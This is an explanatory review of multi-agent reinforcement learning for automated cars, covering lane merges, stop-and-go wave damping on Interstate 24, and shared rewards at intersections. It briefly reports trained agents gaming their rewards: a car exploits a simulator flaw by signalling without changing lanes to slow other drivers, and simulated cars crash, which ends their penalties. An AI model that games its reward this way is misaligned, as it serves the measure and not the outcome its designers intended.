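The cars may have found a method that doesn't depend on the count. Yan and colleagues later showed that such a method exists by training a shared network to control 20 per cent of the cars on a shorter road with the same pattern of lanes. These automated cars weren't given the count, but they observed which vehicles in the lane about to join theirs were automated. They learned to let vehicles through in groups rather than one at a time from alternate lanes.

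From this behaviour, Yan and colleagues derived a simple rule. An automated car near the merge waits while the vehicle just behind it in the other lane has a human driver, and goes when that vehicle is automated. Suppose an automated car in the left lane has just gone. The automated car in the right lane waits while the human drivers behind the left-hand car pass. When the next automated car arrives in the left lane, the right-hand car goes, and the new arrival waits while the human drivers behind the right-hand car pass. At most inflows, this rule performed about as well as the trained network.

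Vinitsky and colleagues' cars may instead have learned to follow a timetable, with each lane going at set times. This was possible in principle because the cars had a clock and knew their lanes, and it would need neither a count nor any signal between cars.

Another possibility is that the cars inferred the state of the bottleneck from the vehicles they could detect. A stopped vehicle there suggests a jam, and a fast one suggests free flow. Poudel, Li and Heaslip (2023) showed in *EnduRL* that local traffic contains such clues. They trained a separate network to predict the state of traffic ten time steps ahead, using classes such as free-flowing, congested and about to jam. From the positions and speeds of vehicles within 50 m, the network was right 85 per cent of the time at a similar bottleneck.

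Finally, Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the cars signalled to each other through their motion. For instance, a speed between 2 and 3 m/s could mean that the bottleneck holds up to five vehicles, and one between 3 and 4 m/s that it holds six to ten. Cars behind would observe the speed and adjust.

The experiment gave the cars little opportunity to develop such a code. The network controlled cars only before the bottleneck, so cars inside it, which were best placed to detect a jam, could not choose their speeds. The network also had no memory beyond the counter for standing time, so a car would have had to read the signal from a single observation.

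Signalling is also hard to distinguish from inference. *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments* (2020) tests for it among simulated cars that can send a one-bit message at an intersection. The test uses the mutual information between a car's message $m$ and its later action $a$:

$$I(m;a) = \sum_{m,a} p(m,a)\,\log\frac{p(m,a)}{p(m)\,p(a)}.$$

This is zero if the message reveals nothing about the action. The cars relied more on messages when their perception was less reliable.

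If a car's speed replaced the message, the same measure would be high even in ordinary traffic, because a car that is braking usually then slows down. A better test would change one car's speed only in another car's inputs and check whether the second car responds. It would also check whether the first car drives the same way when no controlled car can observe it, in which case its speed is not a signal. Vinitsky and colleagues report no such test, and they describe their evidence for implicit coordination as circumstantial.

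The evidence is clearer that cars can learn to influence human drivers through signals. In another experiment by Yan and colleagues, one controlled car drove on a two-lane ring with 43 simulated human drivers, and its reward was the average speed of all 44 vehicles. It learned to flash its indicator without changing lanes, which slowed drivers in the next lane at the right moments and smoothed out their stop-and-go waves. This worked because of a flaw in the simulator, although real drivers might also slow down for an indicator. Because only one car was controlled, the experiment doesn't show that copies of a network learn to signal to each other.

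The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) reports that evidence on learned signalling remains limited, even where cars can send messages. It notes that cars can learn to yield and take turns from rewards alone, without learned messages.

### Lane changes and rougher drivers

The ban on lane changing matters a lot. When Vinitsky and colleagues lifted it for the human drivers without retraining the network, outflow fell sharply at low penetration rates. As soon as one controlled car set off, human drivers stuck behind the other controlled cars changed lanes to follow it. At higher rates the loss was smaller, because another controlled car soon reached the front of the moving lane. Training with lane changes allowed did not produce strong results either.

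The simulator may exaggerate the problem because its cars change lanes instantly. Vinitsky and colleagues also suggest painting lines to forbid lane changes at the bottleneck, which would be cheap. The cars would then depend on road markings, though not on electronics in the road.

Poudel and colleagues tested a different simplification, the smoothness of simulated drivers. In the Intelligent Driver Model with random noise, 92 per cent of accelerations lie within 0.5 m/s² of zero, compared with 68 per cent on a motorway in Tennessee. They added disturbances based on the Tennessee data to a bottleneck that narrows from eight lanes to four to two. Their controlled cars shared one policy and used only on-board sensing.

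| Penetration rate | Throughput (vehicles per hour) | Fuel economy (miles per gallon) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,652 | 15.8 |
| 5% | 2,086 | 10.9 |
| 20% | 2,270 | 9.2 |
| 40% | 2,340 | 8.7 |
| 60% | 2,034 | 7.8 |

An earlier learned controller that received traffic density did little better than human driving in these conditions, reaching 1,682 at 5 per cent and 1,694 at 40 per cent. Gains measured in simulations with smooth drivers may therefore shrink when drivers are less smooth.

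The reward in Poudel and colleagues' experiment was largely individual. Each car earned reward for its own speed and penalties for harsh acceleration, speeding up into congestion and braking as congestion cleared. The reward didn't include outflow, yet throughput rose by up to 41 per cent. The designers had already built some knowledge of good traffic behaviour into the penalties, so the network didn't have to discover it from a team reward. The higher throughput also came with a large increase in fuel use.

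The decline at 60 per cent resembles the weakness of copied policies. The network that classified congestion had learned from traffic in which all the nearby vehicles behaved like human drivers. Its accuracy fell when more of the cars were automated, because they behaved in ways that were missing from its training data.

### Planning who waits

Cars can coordinate more directly if they exchange messages. In *Optimizing Highway Traffic Flow in Mixed Autonomy* (Liu, Xie and Xiong, 2025), cars near a bottleneck where three lanes become two decide one after another whether to speed up or hold traffic back. Each car considers the others' latest decisions, so two cars in the same position can choose differently. In simulations of a Shanghai expressway, this approach reduced travel time compared with conventional planning methods, but it assumes that messages arrive instantly.

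*World-Model-Guided Plan Search for Cooperative Mixed-Traffic Control at Bottlenecks* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds explicit plans to a policy that has already learned to drive at a bottleneck. A plan specifies which cars should slow down, in which lanes, to what speed, when and for how long. A program searches for promising plans with a fast predictive model of traffic, then tests the best in a full simulator. While a plan runs, it overrides the learned policy in the chosen cars.

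With 60 per cent of the cars automated and 2,800 cars entering per hour, the plans cut total delay by 14.3 per cent compared with the learned policy alone, so training had missed a good deal of useful cooperation. The plans beat a hand-written set by only 3.8 per cent, which means much of that cooperation was simple enough for people to design.

Total outflow does not show who waits, so Peng and colleagues also reject any plan that adds more than ten seconds to the average delay of automated cars, human drivers or the vehicles from any one lane. In the final tests, the worst-affected group waited 6.2 seconds longer on average.

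## Stop-and-go waves: a controller trained on one car and copied to a hundred

Vinitsky and colleagues trained their bottleneck cars together but did not test them on a road. The CIRCLES Consortium, a group of universities working with Nissan, Toyota and General Motors, trained a neural network in a simulator with a single controlled car. In November 2022, its researchers ran copies of the network in up to a hundred cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. Vehicles close behind those cars drove more smoothly than vehicles further back, but it is still unclear how much fuel the fleet saved. The cars used recommended speeds from a central server as well as data from their own sensors.

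### How a wave grows and how one car can damp it

In dense traffic, drivers tend to exaggerate the speed changes of the car ahead. Suppose the first car's speed swings by $A_0$ either side of its average, and each driver behind multiplies the swing by $k$. The speed of the $m$-th driver then swings by

$$A_m = k^m A_0.$$

If $k$ is 1.03, the swing doubles over 24 drivers. When $m$ drivers follow a controlled car that multiplies the swing by $g$, the whole group multiplies it by $g k^m$, and waves die out along the road if this is below 1. At a penetration rate of 4 per cent, 24 drivers follow each controlled car, so it has to remove about half of the swing. At 10 per cent, only nine drivers follow each controlled car, and removing a quarter is enough.

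To damp a wave, a car needs room to let the gap ahead grow when the car in front speeds up and shrink when that car brakes. If the car in front swings between 5 and 15 m/s once a minute, a car that holds a steady 10 m/s needs a gap that varies by $5 \times 60/\pi$, or about 95 m. A car that only halves the swing needs roughly half that variation.

In 2008, Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues produced stop-and-go waves with real drivers on a circular track. Stern, Cui and colleagues repeated the experiment with 21 human drivers and one automated car (*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, 2017). The 22 cars started evenly spaced on a 260 m circle, waves soon appeared, and the automated car removed them, according to Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, 2023). The drivers knew only that they should close gaps while driving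 safely.

That car followed a fixed formula called FollowerStopper, which holds the car at a chosen speed when the gap is large, adjusts its speed to the car ahead as the gap shrinks, and stops it if the gap gets too short. Researchers at Berkeley later trained networks that did the same job in simulation.

The fuel savings on the ring were large, but estimates differ. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) puts them at 20 to 40 per cent, while *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 per cent. Neither figure applies to a motorway. Ji and colleagues point out that the ring cars drove at under 30 mph and met about seven waves per mile, roughly ten times as many as cars meet in real traffic.

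### Training one car on recorded traffic

A full simulation of Interstate 24 would have needed careful calibration and run slowly, so the team built a simpler one with a single lane. An instrumented car recorded its speed on drives along 14.5 km of the motorway. In the simulator, a lead vehicle repeats one of these recordings, the controlled car follows it, and simulated human drivers follow the controlled car. The simulated drivers use the Intelligent Driver Model with settings that make stop-and-go waves grow.

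*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that sets the car's acceleration. The researchers trained it with PPO, using one controlled car and 24 drivers, on random 50-second segments of four recordings with many stop-and-go waves. Training took about six hours on 90 processors.

The lead vehicle replays a recording, so it cannot react to anything behind it. In a merge simulation, this would omit most of the important interactions. It matters less for stop-and-go waves because they travel backwards, so a car that damps them mainly affects the traffic behind it. Training a single car also simplifies credit assignment, because no other learning car can have caused a change in the reward.

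Choosing the reward was harder. Jang and colleagues first penalised the car for its own fuel use and for harsh acceleration. Some simulated cars crashed, which ended the penalties, and others left enormous gaps. The second version added a penalty for gaps outside set limits, but the crashes continued, and even when the controlled car saved fuel, the traffic as a whole did not. The third version counted the fuel used by the car and the 24 drivers behind it. The crashes stopped, and miles per gallon for the whole group rose by 20 per cent. This version also gave the network the recent speeds of the car ahead and a longer training horizon, so the new reward may not explain all of the improvement.

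### Fuel savings as copies are added

Lichtlé and colleagues then tested copies of their network in a line of 200 vehicles, using six recordings kept out of training. The table shows the gain in miles per gallon for all vehicles together, compared with simulated human driving. In some tests, simulated drivers could cut in front of the controlled cars or leave the lane.

| Recorded traffic | 4% controlled | 4%, with lane changes | 10% controlled | 10%, with lane changes |
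|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly free-flowing | 4.3% | 6.1% | 7.3% | 8.4% |
| Average of all six | 11.1% | 9.2% | 16.6% | 13.8% |
| Strongest waves | 20.0% | 15.4% | 29.0% | 18.6% |

A gain in miles per gallon overstates the fuel saved. The 15.4 per cent gain, for example, means 13.3 per cent less fuel per mile. In the same run, 5 per cent fewer vehicles got through because the controlled cars left larger gaps.

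The network had trained as the only controlled car among 25 vehicles, yet 20 copies in a line of 200 did better than eight. At the bottleneck, by contrast, a policy trained at one penetration rate did much worse at a higher one. The added copies brought diminishing returns, since going from eight to 20 raised the average gain by only half. This makes sense if each controlled car smooths traffic that the one ahead has already partly smoothed. Jang and colleagues observed the same pattern in a similar test, where controlled cars further back left smaller gaps.

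These tests don't show whether joint training would have done better, because Lichtlé and colleagues did not train a joint version. They suggest it as future work, to make the cars more robust to each other and perhaps let them cooperate. Some of the same researchers had already trained a controller jointly for a simulated stretch of Interstate 210 in California. With 10 per cent of cars controlled, it cut average fuel consumption by 25 per cent without reducing throughput. But the road, the traffic and the controller's inputs were different, so comparing the two results can't show whether joint training works better.

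### The version that went on the road

The team needed a controller that would run on many ordinary cars, but outside software could not read the radar on some of them. The final network therefore works through adaptive cruise control, the standard system that holds a set speed and slows for the car ahead. The network chooses the speed setting and one of three following gaps, about 1.2, 1.5 or 2 seconds.

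The network's inputs include the car's speed, its current settings, a recommended maximum gap, and whether a vehicle is within about 80 m. They do not include that vehicle's speed or distance, although the cruise control still uses both. The network also receives a target speed from a server. Below 60 mph, it also gets targets for points 200 m, 500 m and 1 km ahead, along with a short history of its speeds, accelerations and requests.

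The reward at each step is

$$r_t = 1 - c_1 a_t^2 - c_2\big(v_t - v_t^{\text{plan}}\big)^2 - \frac{c_3}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}E_{i,t} - c_4\,\mathbf{1}\big[h_t \le h_{\min}\ \text{or}\ h_t \ge h_{\max}\big].$$

Here $a_t$ is the car's acceleration, $v_t$ its speed, and $v_t^{\text{plan}}$ the server's target speed. $E_{i,t}$ is the fuel consumption of vehicle $i$, where vehicle 1 is the controlled car and the rest are the human-driven vehicles behind it. The last term penalises a gap $h_t$ that is too short or too long. The reward covers the controlled car and the human drivers behind it but no other controlled cars, so it is neither an individual reward nor a team reward in the usual sense.

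Without a maximum gap, the car could save the most fuel by stopping. For the acceleration version, the researchers set the maximum at 120 m or six seconds, whichever is longer. A safety layer makes the car speed up if the gap exceeds that limit. It also brakes hard if a cautious estimate puts a collision less than six seconds away.

The road version relies on the cruise control's own braking. Software also keeps each speed setting between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second, and always between 20 and 73 mph. With these limits, a bad output from the network would usually cause awkward driving rather than a crash.

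In simulation, with 4 per cent of cars controlled, the final controller cut fuel per mile by 17 to 23 per cent in traffic with a strong wave, depending on how the server set its targets. At a bottleneck it saved only 3 per cent, but throughput rose by 15 per cent. In free-flowing traffic it saved no fuel, by design. A network trained for low speeds saved 25 per cent there but cut the average speed from 72 to 52 mph, so the team switched to a second network above 60 mph.

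### Advice from a server

*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how a server set the target speeds. Each controlled car sent its speed and position to the server once a second over the mobile network. The server combined these reports with commercial traffic data, which gave average speeds for stretches of about half a mile and arrived about three minutes late. It then estimated the traffic ahead, worked out a smoother speed profile for the road, and sent targets back to the cars.

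The cars sent each other no direct messages, and Lichtlé and colleagues say that their design has "no explicit communication between AVs". But on the road, one car's report could change the target that a central computer sent to another car. The fleet was therefore communicating indirectly, even though each network could depart from its target with some loss of reward.

The cars might have managed without the server if they could have observed the car ahead. When Lichtlé and colleagues removed the targets from their acceleration controller, the gain on the recording with the strongest waves fell only from 20.0 to 16.9 per cent. Jang and colleagues report a similar result for a network that learned to imitate a controller that had traffic data from further ahead. Using only its own car's speed and data on the vehicle in front, the network saved 14.5 per cent of energy on average, compared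 with 16.6 per cent for the original controller. But both controllers had inputs that the road version lacked. Without the server, the road version would have had little input beyond its own car's speed and whether there was a car nearby.

### A week on Interstate 24

The cars drove in the morning rush hour from 14 to 18 November 2022, with a trained driver in each. According to Jang and colleagues' log, more than 80 Nissans ran ordinary cruise control on Monday while five ran the network. Bad weather kept the main fleet off the road on Tuesday. The network ran in more than 80 cars on Wednesday, when the server was offline for about ten minutes, and again on Thursday, when the server responded slowly or not at all. Friday was the only day on which the log recorded a hundred cars and no problems.

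A system of 276 cameras recorded every vehicle on 4.2 miles of the motorway. It produced about 600,000 vehicle tracks each morning. Most covered only a few hundred metres because the software often lost a vehicle and counted it as a new one when it reappeared. About 1 per cent of the data points came from controlled cars.

Traffic varies too much from day to day for a simple comparison with days without the controlled cars, so Jang and colleagues compared vehicles at different distances behind the nearest active controlled car, using data from Wednesday to Friday. Speeds varied less close behind a controlled car, and vehicles there burned less fuel per second. They also measured how widely speeds and accelerations were scattered in slower traffic on Friday. The determinant of the variance matrix was 10.23 for vehicles up to 300 m behind a controlled car and 14.40 for those 300 to 600 m behind.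 The area of the scatter grows with the square root of the determinant, so it was about 16 per cent smaller for the closer group.

This is consistent with damping, but the evidence on fuel is weaker than it looks. Vehicles close behind a controlled car were also slower on average, and a slower vehicle can burn less fuel per second but use as much per mile because it takes longer to cover the distance. Vehicles far behind any controlled car may have been on different parts of the road or driving at a different time of the morning. The analysis also combines days when the server was working and days when it wasn't, so it can't show how much the server's advice contributed.

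Hayat and colleagues studied one Toyota that took part on the Wednesday, using a hand-designed controller. Over the 1.4 km behind it, the variance of speed was 50 per cent lower than among the cars in front, although waves began to reappear about 600 m back. The study covered only one car in one rush hour, and waves also fade on their own, so the result may have been due to chance. Still, it suggests how far a controlled car's influence reaches, and that a car can damp waves without a trained network.

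Ji and colleagues later estimated how much smoothing could save, using nine weeks of peak-hour data from the same cameras. They reconstructed typical journeys and, for each one, calculated a smoother journey with the same start, end and duration. The smoothed car could never get ahead of the original or fall more than a set distance behind it. With a limit of 0.1 mile (160 m), smoothing cut carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars by 10 to 14 per cent, depending on the lane. Trucks could save about twice as much, so such controllers might be more useful in truck fleets than in fleets of family cars.

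Ji and colleagues also credit the 2022 field test with a reduction of 12 to 16 per cent. That figure is hard to accept for the whole motorway, because their own calculation allows about that much when every passenger car drives smoothly, and the test controlled only about one vehicle in a hundred. The two figures come from different fuel models and different days, but a saving of that size is more plausible for vehicles close behind a controlled car.

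The 160 m limit is also generous. Ji and colleagues note that in earlier field experiments, large gaps led other drivers to cut in and impatient drivers to tailgate.

### When copies are enough

Copying one controller to many cars suits this task partly because the cars were so far apart. Hayat and colleagues expected 1 to 3 per cent of vehicles to be automated. If a lane holds 40 vehicles per kilometre, its controlled cars are 0.8 to 2.5 km apart. Waves return after about 600 m, so each controlled car mostly meets waves made by the human drivers between it and the controlled car ahead, as it did in training. Each car removes some of any wave that reaches it, without needing to coordinate with the others.

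*Learning Generalizable Multi-Lane Mixed-Autonomy Behaviors in Single Lane Representations of Traffic* (Kreidieh, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to a direct comparison with joint training. The researchers trained shared networks on simulated ring roads with one, two, three or four controlled cars, lengthening the ring each time. Each car had an individual reward for driving smoothly at the speed the traffic could sustain. They then installed the networks, without further training, in 5 per cent of the cars on a simulated mile of Interstate 210. Going from one training car to two produced most of the reduction in time spent stationary, and adding more cars made little further difference.

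The improvement probably comes more from the ring than from cooperation. On a small ring, a car's effect on the traffic behind it soon reaches the traffic ahead of it, which never happens on a motorway. A longer ring with a second controlled car weakens this feedback loop. The Nashville team's simulator had no such loop, so a second controlled car would probably have added less there.

When Kreidieh and colleagues trained without lane changes, the cars followed too closely on the motorway and sometimes passed waves on. Randomly inserting and removing cars on the ring to mimic lane changes largely fixed this, but doing it four times as often as on the real road made the cars leave needlessly large gaps.

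Copies of the controller should do worse as the controlled cars get closer together. If each vehicle takes up 25 m of road, a group of 25 with one controlled car takes up 625 m, and an extra 60 m gap in front of that car lengthens the group by a tenth. At a penetration rate of 40 per cent, the same gap in front of every controlled car would nearly double the length of the queue. Training on one car doesn't teach the controller to account for this, because the simulator contains only one such gap. The controller's tendency to leave smaller gaps in smoother traffic would help, but nobody has tested the controller on a road at such high penetration rates.

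When two copies of the controller compete for the same opening, as may have happened in the 2018 motorway simulation, their combined effect is no longer the sum of their individual effects. In this case, the controller can learn something from joint training that it could not learn from a recording of human traffic.

Researchers still often train a single car. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) puts one controlled car in a short line behind a vehicle that replays recorded speeds, and focuses on differences in mass, engine response and tyre grip. This addresses a practical problem with copying a policy to other cars, which may not handle like the one in the simulator.

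Yan and colleagues applied a single training method to six simulated road systems, including rings and bottlenecks, and typically improved on human driving by 15 to 60 per cent. However, they appear to have trained a separate policy for each system, so Kreidieh and colleagues' transfer from a ring to a motorway is better evidence that one policy can work on more than one kind of road. Yan and colleagues also wrote in 2022 that they did not expect policies to transfer from simulation to real traffic in the near future. That November, several of the same researchers took part in the Nashville test, which did transfer a policy to real traffic, but for the much narrower task of choosing a speed within one lane.

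### Robotaxis that obstruct each other

Robotaxi companies also run the same software in many cars, and those cars do compete for space. There is no public evidence that the companies use the training described here, so we can't use their mishaps to judge whether copying or joint training works better. The mishaps are still real examples of what can happen when a car's neighbours behave exactly as it does.

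In August 2024, people living near a San Francisco car park used by Waymo complained that its empty cars were honking at each other in the middle of the night. Waymo said it had recently programmed the cars to honk when another vehicle reversed towards them. The rule worked well in the city, where the other vehicle usually had a human driver, but in the car park dozens of Waymo cars were setting off each other's horns as they manoeuvred. The company changed the software.

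A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 caused a more serious problem. Waymo's cars could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes stopped and requested confirmation from remote staff first, which was a sensible precaution for a single car. With lights out across much of the city, so many cars sent requests at once that the replies were delayed, and stationary robotaxis blocked junctions.

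## Intersections and roundabouts: rewarding a car for its neighbours' progress

The controlled cars on Interstate 24 were so far apart that they rarely had to deal with each other. Cars at an intersection have to settle who goes first every few seconds, and the car that waits loses time so that another can pass. A car rewarded for its own progress has little reason to wait, but rewarding it for everyone's progress makes its own contribution hard to detect. Several groups have tried a compromise, rewarding each car partly for nearby cars' progress. With one such method, 79 per cent of cars got through a simulated intersection, compared with 60 per cent of cars rewarded only for their own progress, though later tests showed a smaller lead.

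### Why intersections are harder than motorways

On a motorway, all the cars around you move in the same direction. A car 20 m behind another and closing at 2 m/s has ten seconds to react, and braking is usually safe. At an intersection, two cars travelling at 10 m/s, each 20 m from the point where their paths cross, have two seconds. They crash if both keep going, and if both brake they face the same choice again.

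Cars at an intersection also affect each other in every direction. The Nashville team could train its controller behind a recorded vehicle, but at an intersection a recorded car would drive into a learner that had right of way. Four cars can block each other in a circle, each waiting for the next. Since the four approaches look much alike, cars running the same network may receive nearly identical observations, which makes ties like the one in the two-car merge game more likely.

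### Weighing a neighbour's progress

In *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) set out to simulate traffic in which drivers pursue their own goals but sometimes give way. Their method, CoPO, trains one network for all the cars. Each car observes its own motion, its route and 72 distance readings like those of a laser scanner, and controls its own steering and acceleration. Its individual reward $r_{i,t}$ increases with progress towards its destination, with a bonus for arriving and a penalty for crashing or leaving the road.

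The neighbourhood reward is the average individual reward of all the cars within 10 m:

$$r^N_{i,t} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal N_i|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_i} r_{j,t}.$$

As Peng and colleagues write it, the set $\mathcal N_i$ includes car $i$ itself. An angle $\phi$, borrowed from a psychological measure of how much people care about others, combines the two rewards:

$$r^C_{i,t} = \cos\phi\; r_{i,t} + \sin\phi\; r^N_{i,t}.$$

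At 0° the car values only its own progress, at 90° only the neighbourhood's, and at −90° it gains when the neighbourhood does badly.

Suppose a car has three others within 10 m. If it pushes in, it earns 1 and the others, which have to stop, earn nothing, so the neighbourhood reward is 0.25. If it waits, it earns 0.4 and the others earn 1 each, for a neighbourhood reward of 0.85.

| Angle | Push in | Wait |
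|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 30° | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| 45° | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 60° | 0.72 | 0.94 |

Waiting earns the car more reward once the angle passes 45°. Even a selfish car sometimes benefits from giving way, because a crash ends its run and any further reward.

The 10 m radius is so short that a car braking early for another 20 m away gets no immediate credit for the other's progress. It gets some credit later only if the two come within that radius.

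### Learning the angle

In a first experiment on a simple roundabout, Peng and colleagues gave each car a random angle between 0° and 90° during training and included it in the car's observation. They then tested the network by giving every car the same angle. Success peaked at an angle between the two extremes. Searching for the best angle on every road would take a lot of work, so CoPO learns it.

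Each new car draws its angle from a bell curve whose mean starts at zero. Training then alternates between two steps. The first improves the policy on the combined reward, using PPO. The second estimates how a slightly different angle would have changed that improvement, and whether the change would have raised the global objective, the total reward of all the cars. For a single angle, the calculation comes down to

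$$\frac{\partial J^G}{\partial\phi} \approx \alpha\; g_G\cdot\big(\cos\phi\; g_N - \sin\phi\; g_I\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $g_G$, $g_N$ and $g_I$ are the changes in the weights that would raise the global, neighbourhood and individual rewards. At $\phi = 0$ the angle rises if helping neighbours and helping everyone call for similar changes. If both products are positive, it settles where

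$$\tan\phi = \frac{g_G\cdot g_N}{g_G\cdot g_I}.$$

The angle moves toward 45° if changes that help neighbours improve overall traffic as much as changes that help the car itself. In the experiments, the angle rose gradually, at a different rate on each kind of road.

The global reward affects only the angle. When Peng and colleagues trained the policy directly on the global reward, no car reached its destination in any of their five scenes. They blame the difficulty of credit assignment, but the cars may also have had the same incentive to stay on the road that caused the jam at the motorway merge.

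### Success, crashes and efficiency

Peng and colleagues tested five scenes in a simulator called MetaDrive. The number of cars at the start ranged from 10 in a car park to 40 at a roundabout or a tollgate. A new car appears whenever one arrives or fails, and a finished car stays in place for two seconds as an obstacle. The researchers trained each method eight times, each time for about 55 hours of simulated traffic.

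The table gives the percentage of cars that reached their destinations. The mean-field critic also receives an average of nearby cars' observations and actions during training. The curriculum starts with a quarter of the cars and adds the rest in stages.

| Scene | Individual reward | Mean-field critic | Curriculum | CoPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 70.8 | 64.3 | 65.5 | 73.7 |
| Intersection | 60.5 | 67.7 | 62.0 | 79.0 |
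| Tollgate | 82.9 | 81.1 | 73.7 | 86.1 |
| Bottleneck | 72.4 | 67.4 | 68.8 | 79.7 |
| Car park | 61.1 | 54.0 | 60.6 | 65.0 |

CoPO did best in every setting, with its largest lead at the intersection. Peng and colleagues also measured crashes per run and efficiency, defined as successes minus failures per unit of time. CoPO did best on both, but they report these results only on a relative scale.

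One control experiment complicates the explanation. It fixed the bell curve's mean at zero, which kept every car's angle close to purely selfish. Success at the intersection still rose to 70.2 per cent, a gain over individual reward about half as large as CoPO's. At the tollgate it fell to 60.5 per cent. If such small angles can shift success by 10 or 20 points, differences of a few points between methods are weak evidence about cooperation.

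The agents' performance also varies greatly as the MetaDrive simulator changes, according to decisionforce's *Code for Coordinated Policy Optimization*, the method's public code repository. metadriverse's *MetaDrive Multi-agent Environment Benchmark Results* gives scores for version 0.2.5, based on the best success rate during each training run. At the intersection, CoPO reached 79.5 per cent and individual reward 71.9, so CoPO's lead shrank from 18.5 points to 7.6. At the tollgate, CoPO reached 27.2 per cent and individual reward 4.4. The curriculum, which had trailed CoPO everywhere, beat it at the tollgate, the bottleneck and the car park.

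Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran these methods in MetaDrive and report the missing crash and efficiency figures in *COIN*. They also tested their own method, COIN, and individual reward with TD3, the algorithm that Vinitsky and colleagues used at the bottleneck. Success and collisions are percentages, and a higher efficiency score is better.

| Scene and measure | Individual, PPO | Mean-field critic | CoPO | Individual, TD3 | COIN |
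|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection: success | 70.0 | 70.0 | 75.2 | 72.7 | 88.8 |
| Intersection: collisions | 18.0 | 19.1 | 16.4 | 21.8 | 3.9 |
| Intersection: efficiency | 42.7 | 44.7 | 49.2 | 59.6 | 68.6 |
| Roundabout: success | 67.0 | 67.0 | 69.0 | 81.1 | 90.7 |
| Roundabout: collisions | 10.5 | 13.3 | 11.8 | 12.1 | 3.2 |
| Roundabout: efficiency | 40.2 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 64.9 | 80.7 |
| Bottleneck: success | 71.5 | 66.7 | 70.6 | 87.9 | 96.3 |
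| Bottleneck: collisions | 11.1 | 14.9 | 10.6 | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| Bottleneck: efficiency | 34.1 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 84.4 | 96.9 |

Here CoPO's lead over PPO with individual reward was five points at the intersection and zero at the bottleneck. Switching from PPO to TD3 while keeping the individual reward gained 14 points at the roundabout and 16 at the bottleneck, far more than CoPO did. CoPO got more cars through than TD3 with individual reward only at the intersection, where cars most need to take turns.

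COIN brings the global reward back without giving up the individual one. Its cars share one policy that uses only local observations on the road. In training, one critic rates each action by the car's own future reward, and another, which receives every car's state and action, rates it by the average reward of all the cars. The policy maximises

$$Q^I(o_i,a_i) + Q^G(o_i,a_i,s,a_{-i}) - V(o_i,s,a_{-i}).$$

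The last term, $V$, estimates the global value independently of car $i$'s action $a_i$, so subtracting it leaves the policy gradient unchanged. Zhang and colleagues say this term improves credit assignment, but the improvement over selfish TD3 more likely comes from the global critic itself. Peng and colleagues found that critics with extra information made training unstable because a car's neighbours keep changing. COIN's critic learns which cars to attend to, which may be why it handles changing neighbours better.

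Even so, about one car in 25 collided at COIN's intersection. Systems with communication have much lower reported failure rates, but on easier problems. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Cooperative Autonomous Driving in Smart Intersections* (2025), Yu, Wang and colleagues had a roadside computer steer three cars through a simulated intersection, with a failure rate below 0.03 per cent. COIN's intersection started with 30 cars, so the difference in failure rates doesn't show how much communication helps. *SIGN-MAPPO* (2026) notes that recent intersection policies still depend on their designers' assumptions about communication and about which vehicles can be controlled.

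### Yielding, queueing and rushing

Peng and colleagues plotted the cars' paths to show how they got through, since the success rates don't. Cars trained on individual reward tended to rush into the middle of the intersection, where they jammed and crashed. Cars trained with CoPO yielded, queued at the tollgate, passed slower cars and reversed in the car park to make room. They also cut across each other's paths. In one plot the other car gives way, and in another it holds its course and the two crash.

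These are selected examples. Peng and colleagues did not count how often cars yielded or rushed, or check whether yielding became more common as the angle rose. Cars could have crashed less because they yielded more or because they steered better.

The cars' learned behaviour seems to carry over to other traffic. When rule-based drivers replaced a quarter of the cars at the tollgate, the success rate fell from 82.9 to 43.6 per cent for cars trained on individual reward, but barely changed for cars trained with CoPO. In the car park, however, CoPO's success rate fell from 65.0 to 38.5 per cent when three-quarters of the cars were rule-based.

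### Equal shares at a motorway merge

*Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic* (Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler neighbourhood reward. Each controlled car receives the plain average of its own reward and its controlled neighbours' rewards, which is equivalent to fixing CoPO's angle at 90°. The individual rewards cover speed (with a weight of 1), collisions (with a weight of 200), following distance and waiting near the end of the slip road. One shared policy drives up to six cars among up to five simulated human drivers.

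When Chen and colleagues replaced the neighbours' average reward with the average over all controlled cars, learning was slower and produced worse final results at every traffic density, and it failed in the heaviest traffic. The table compares collision rates for a similar algorithm with the global reward, their method, and their method with a safety supervisor.

| Traffic | Global reward | Neighbours' reward | Neighbours' reward and supervisor |
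|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Medium | 8% | 7% | 0% |
| Heavy | 52% | 16% | 0% |

In medium traffic, rewarding cars for their neighbours' progress made almost no difference to collisions. In heavy traffic, the cars with this reward also had the advantage of starting from a network trained in lighter traffic.

The supervisor removed the remaining collisions. It ranks the controlled cars by urgency, with those near the end of the slip road first, and adds a tiny random number to each rank to break ties. It then predicts the next eight steps, or 1.6 seconds, for each car in turn and replaces any action that would lead to a crash. Later cars plan around the choices of earlier ones. The average speed in heavy traffic also rose from 21.7 to 22.7 m/s.

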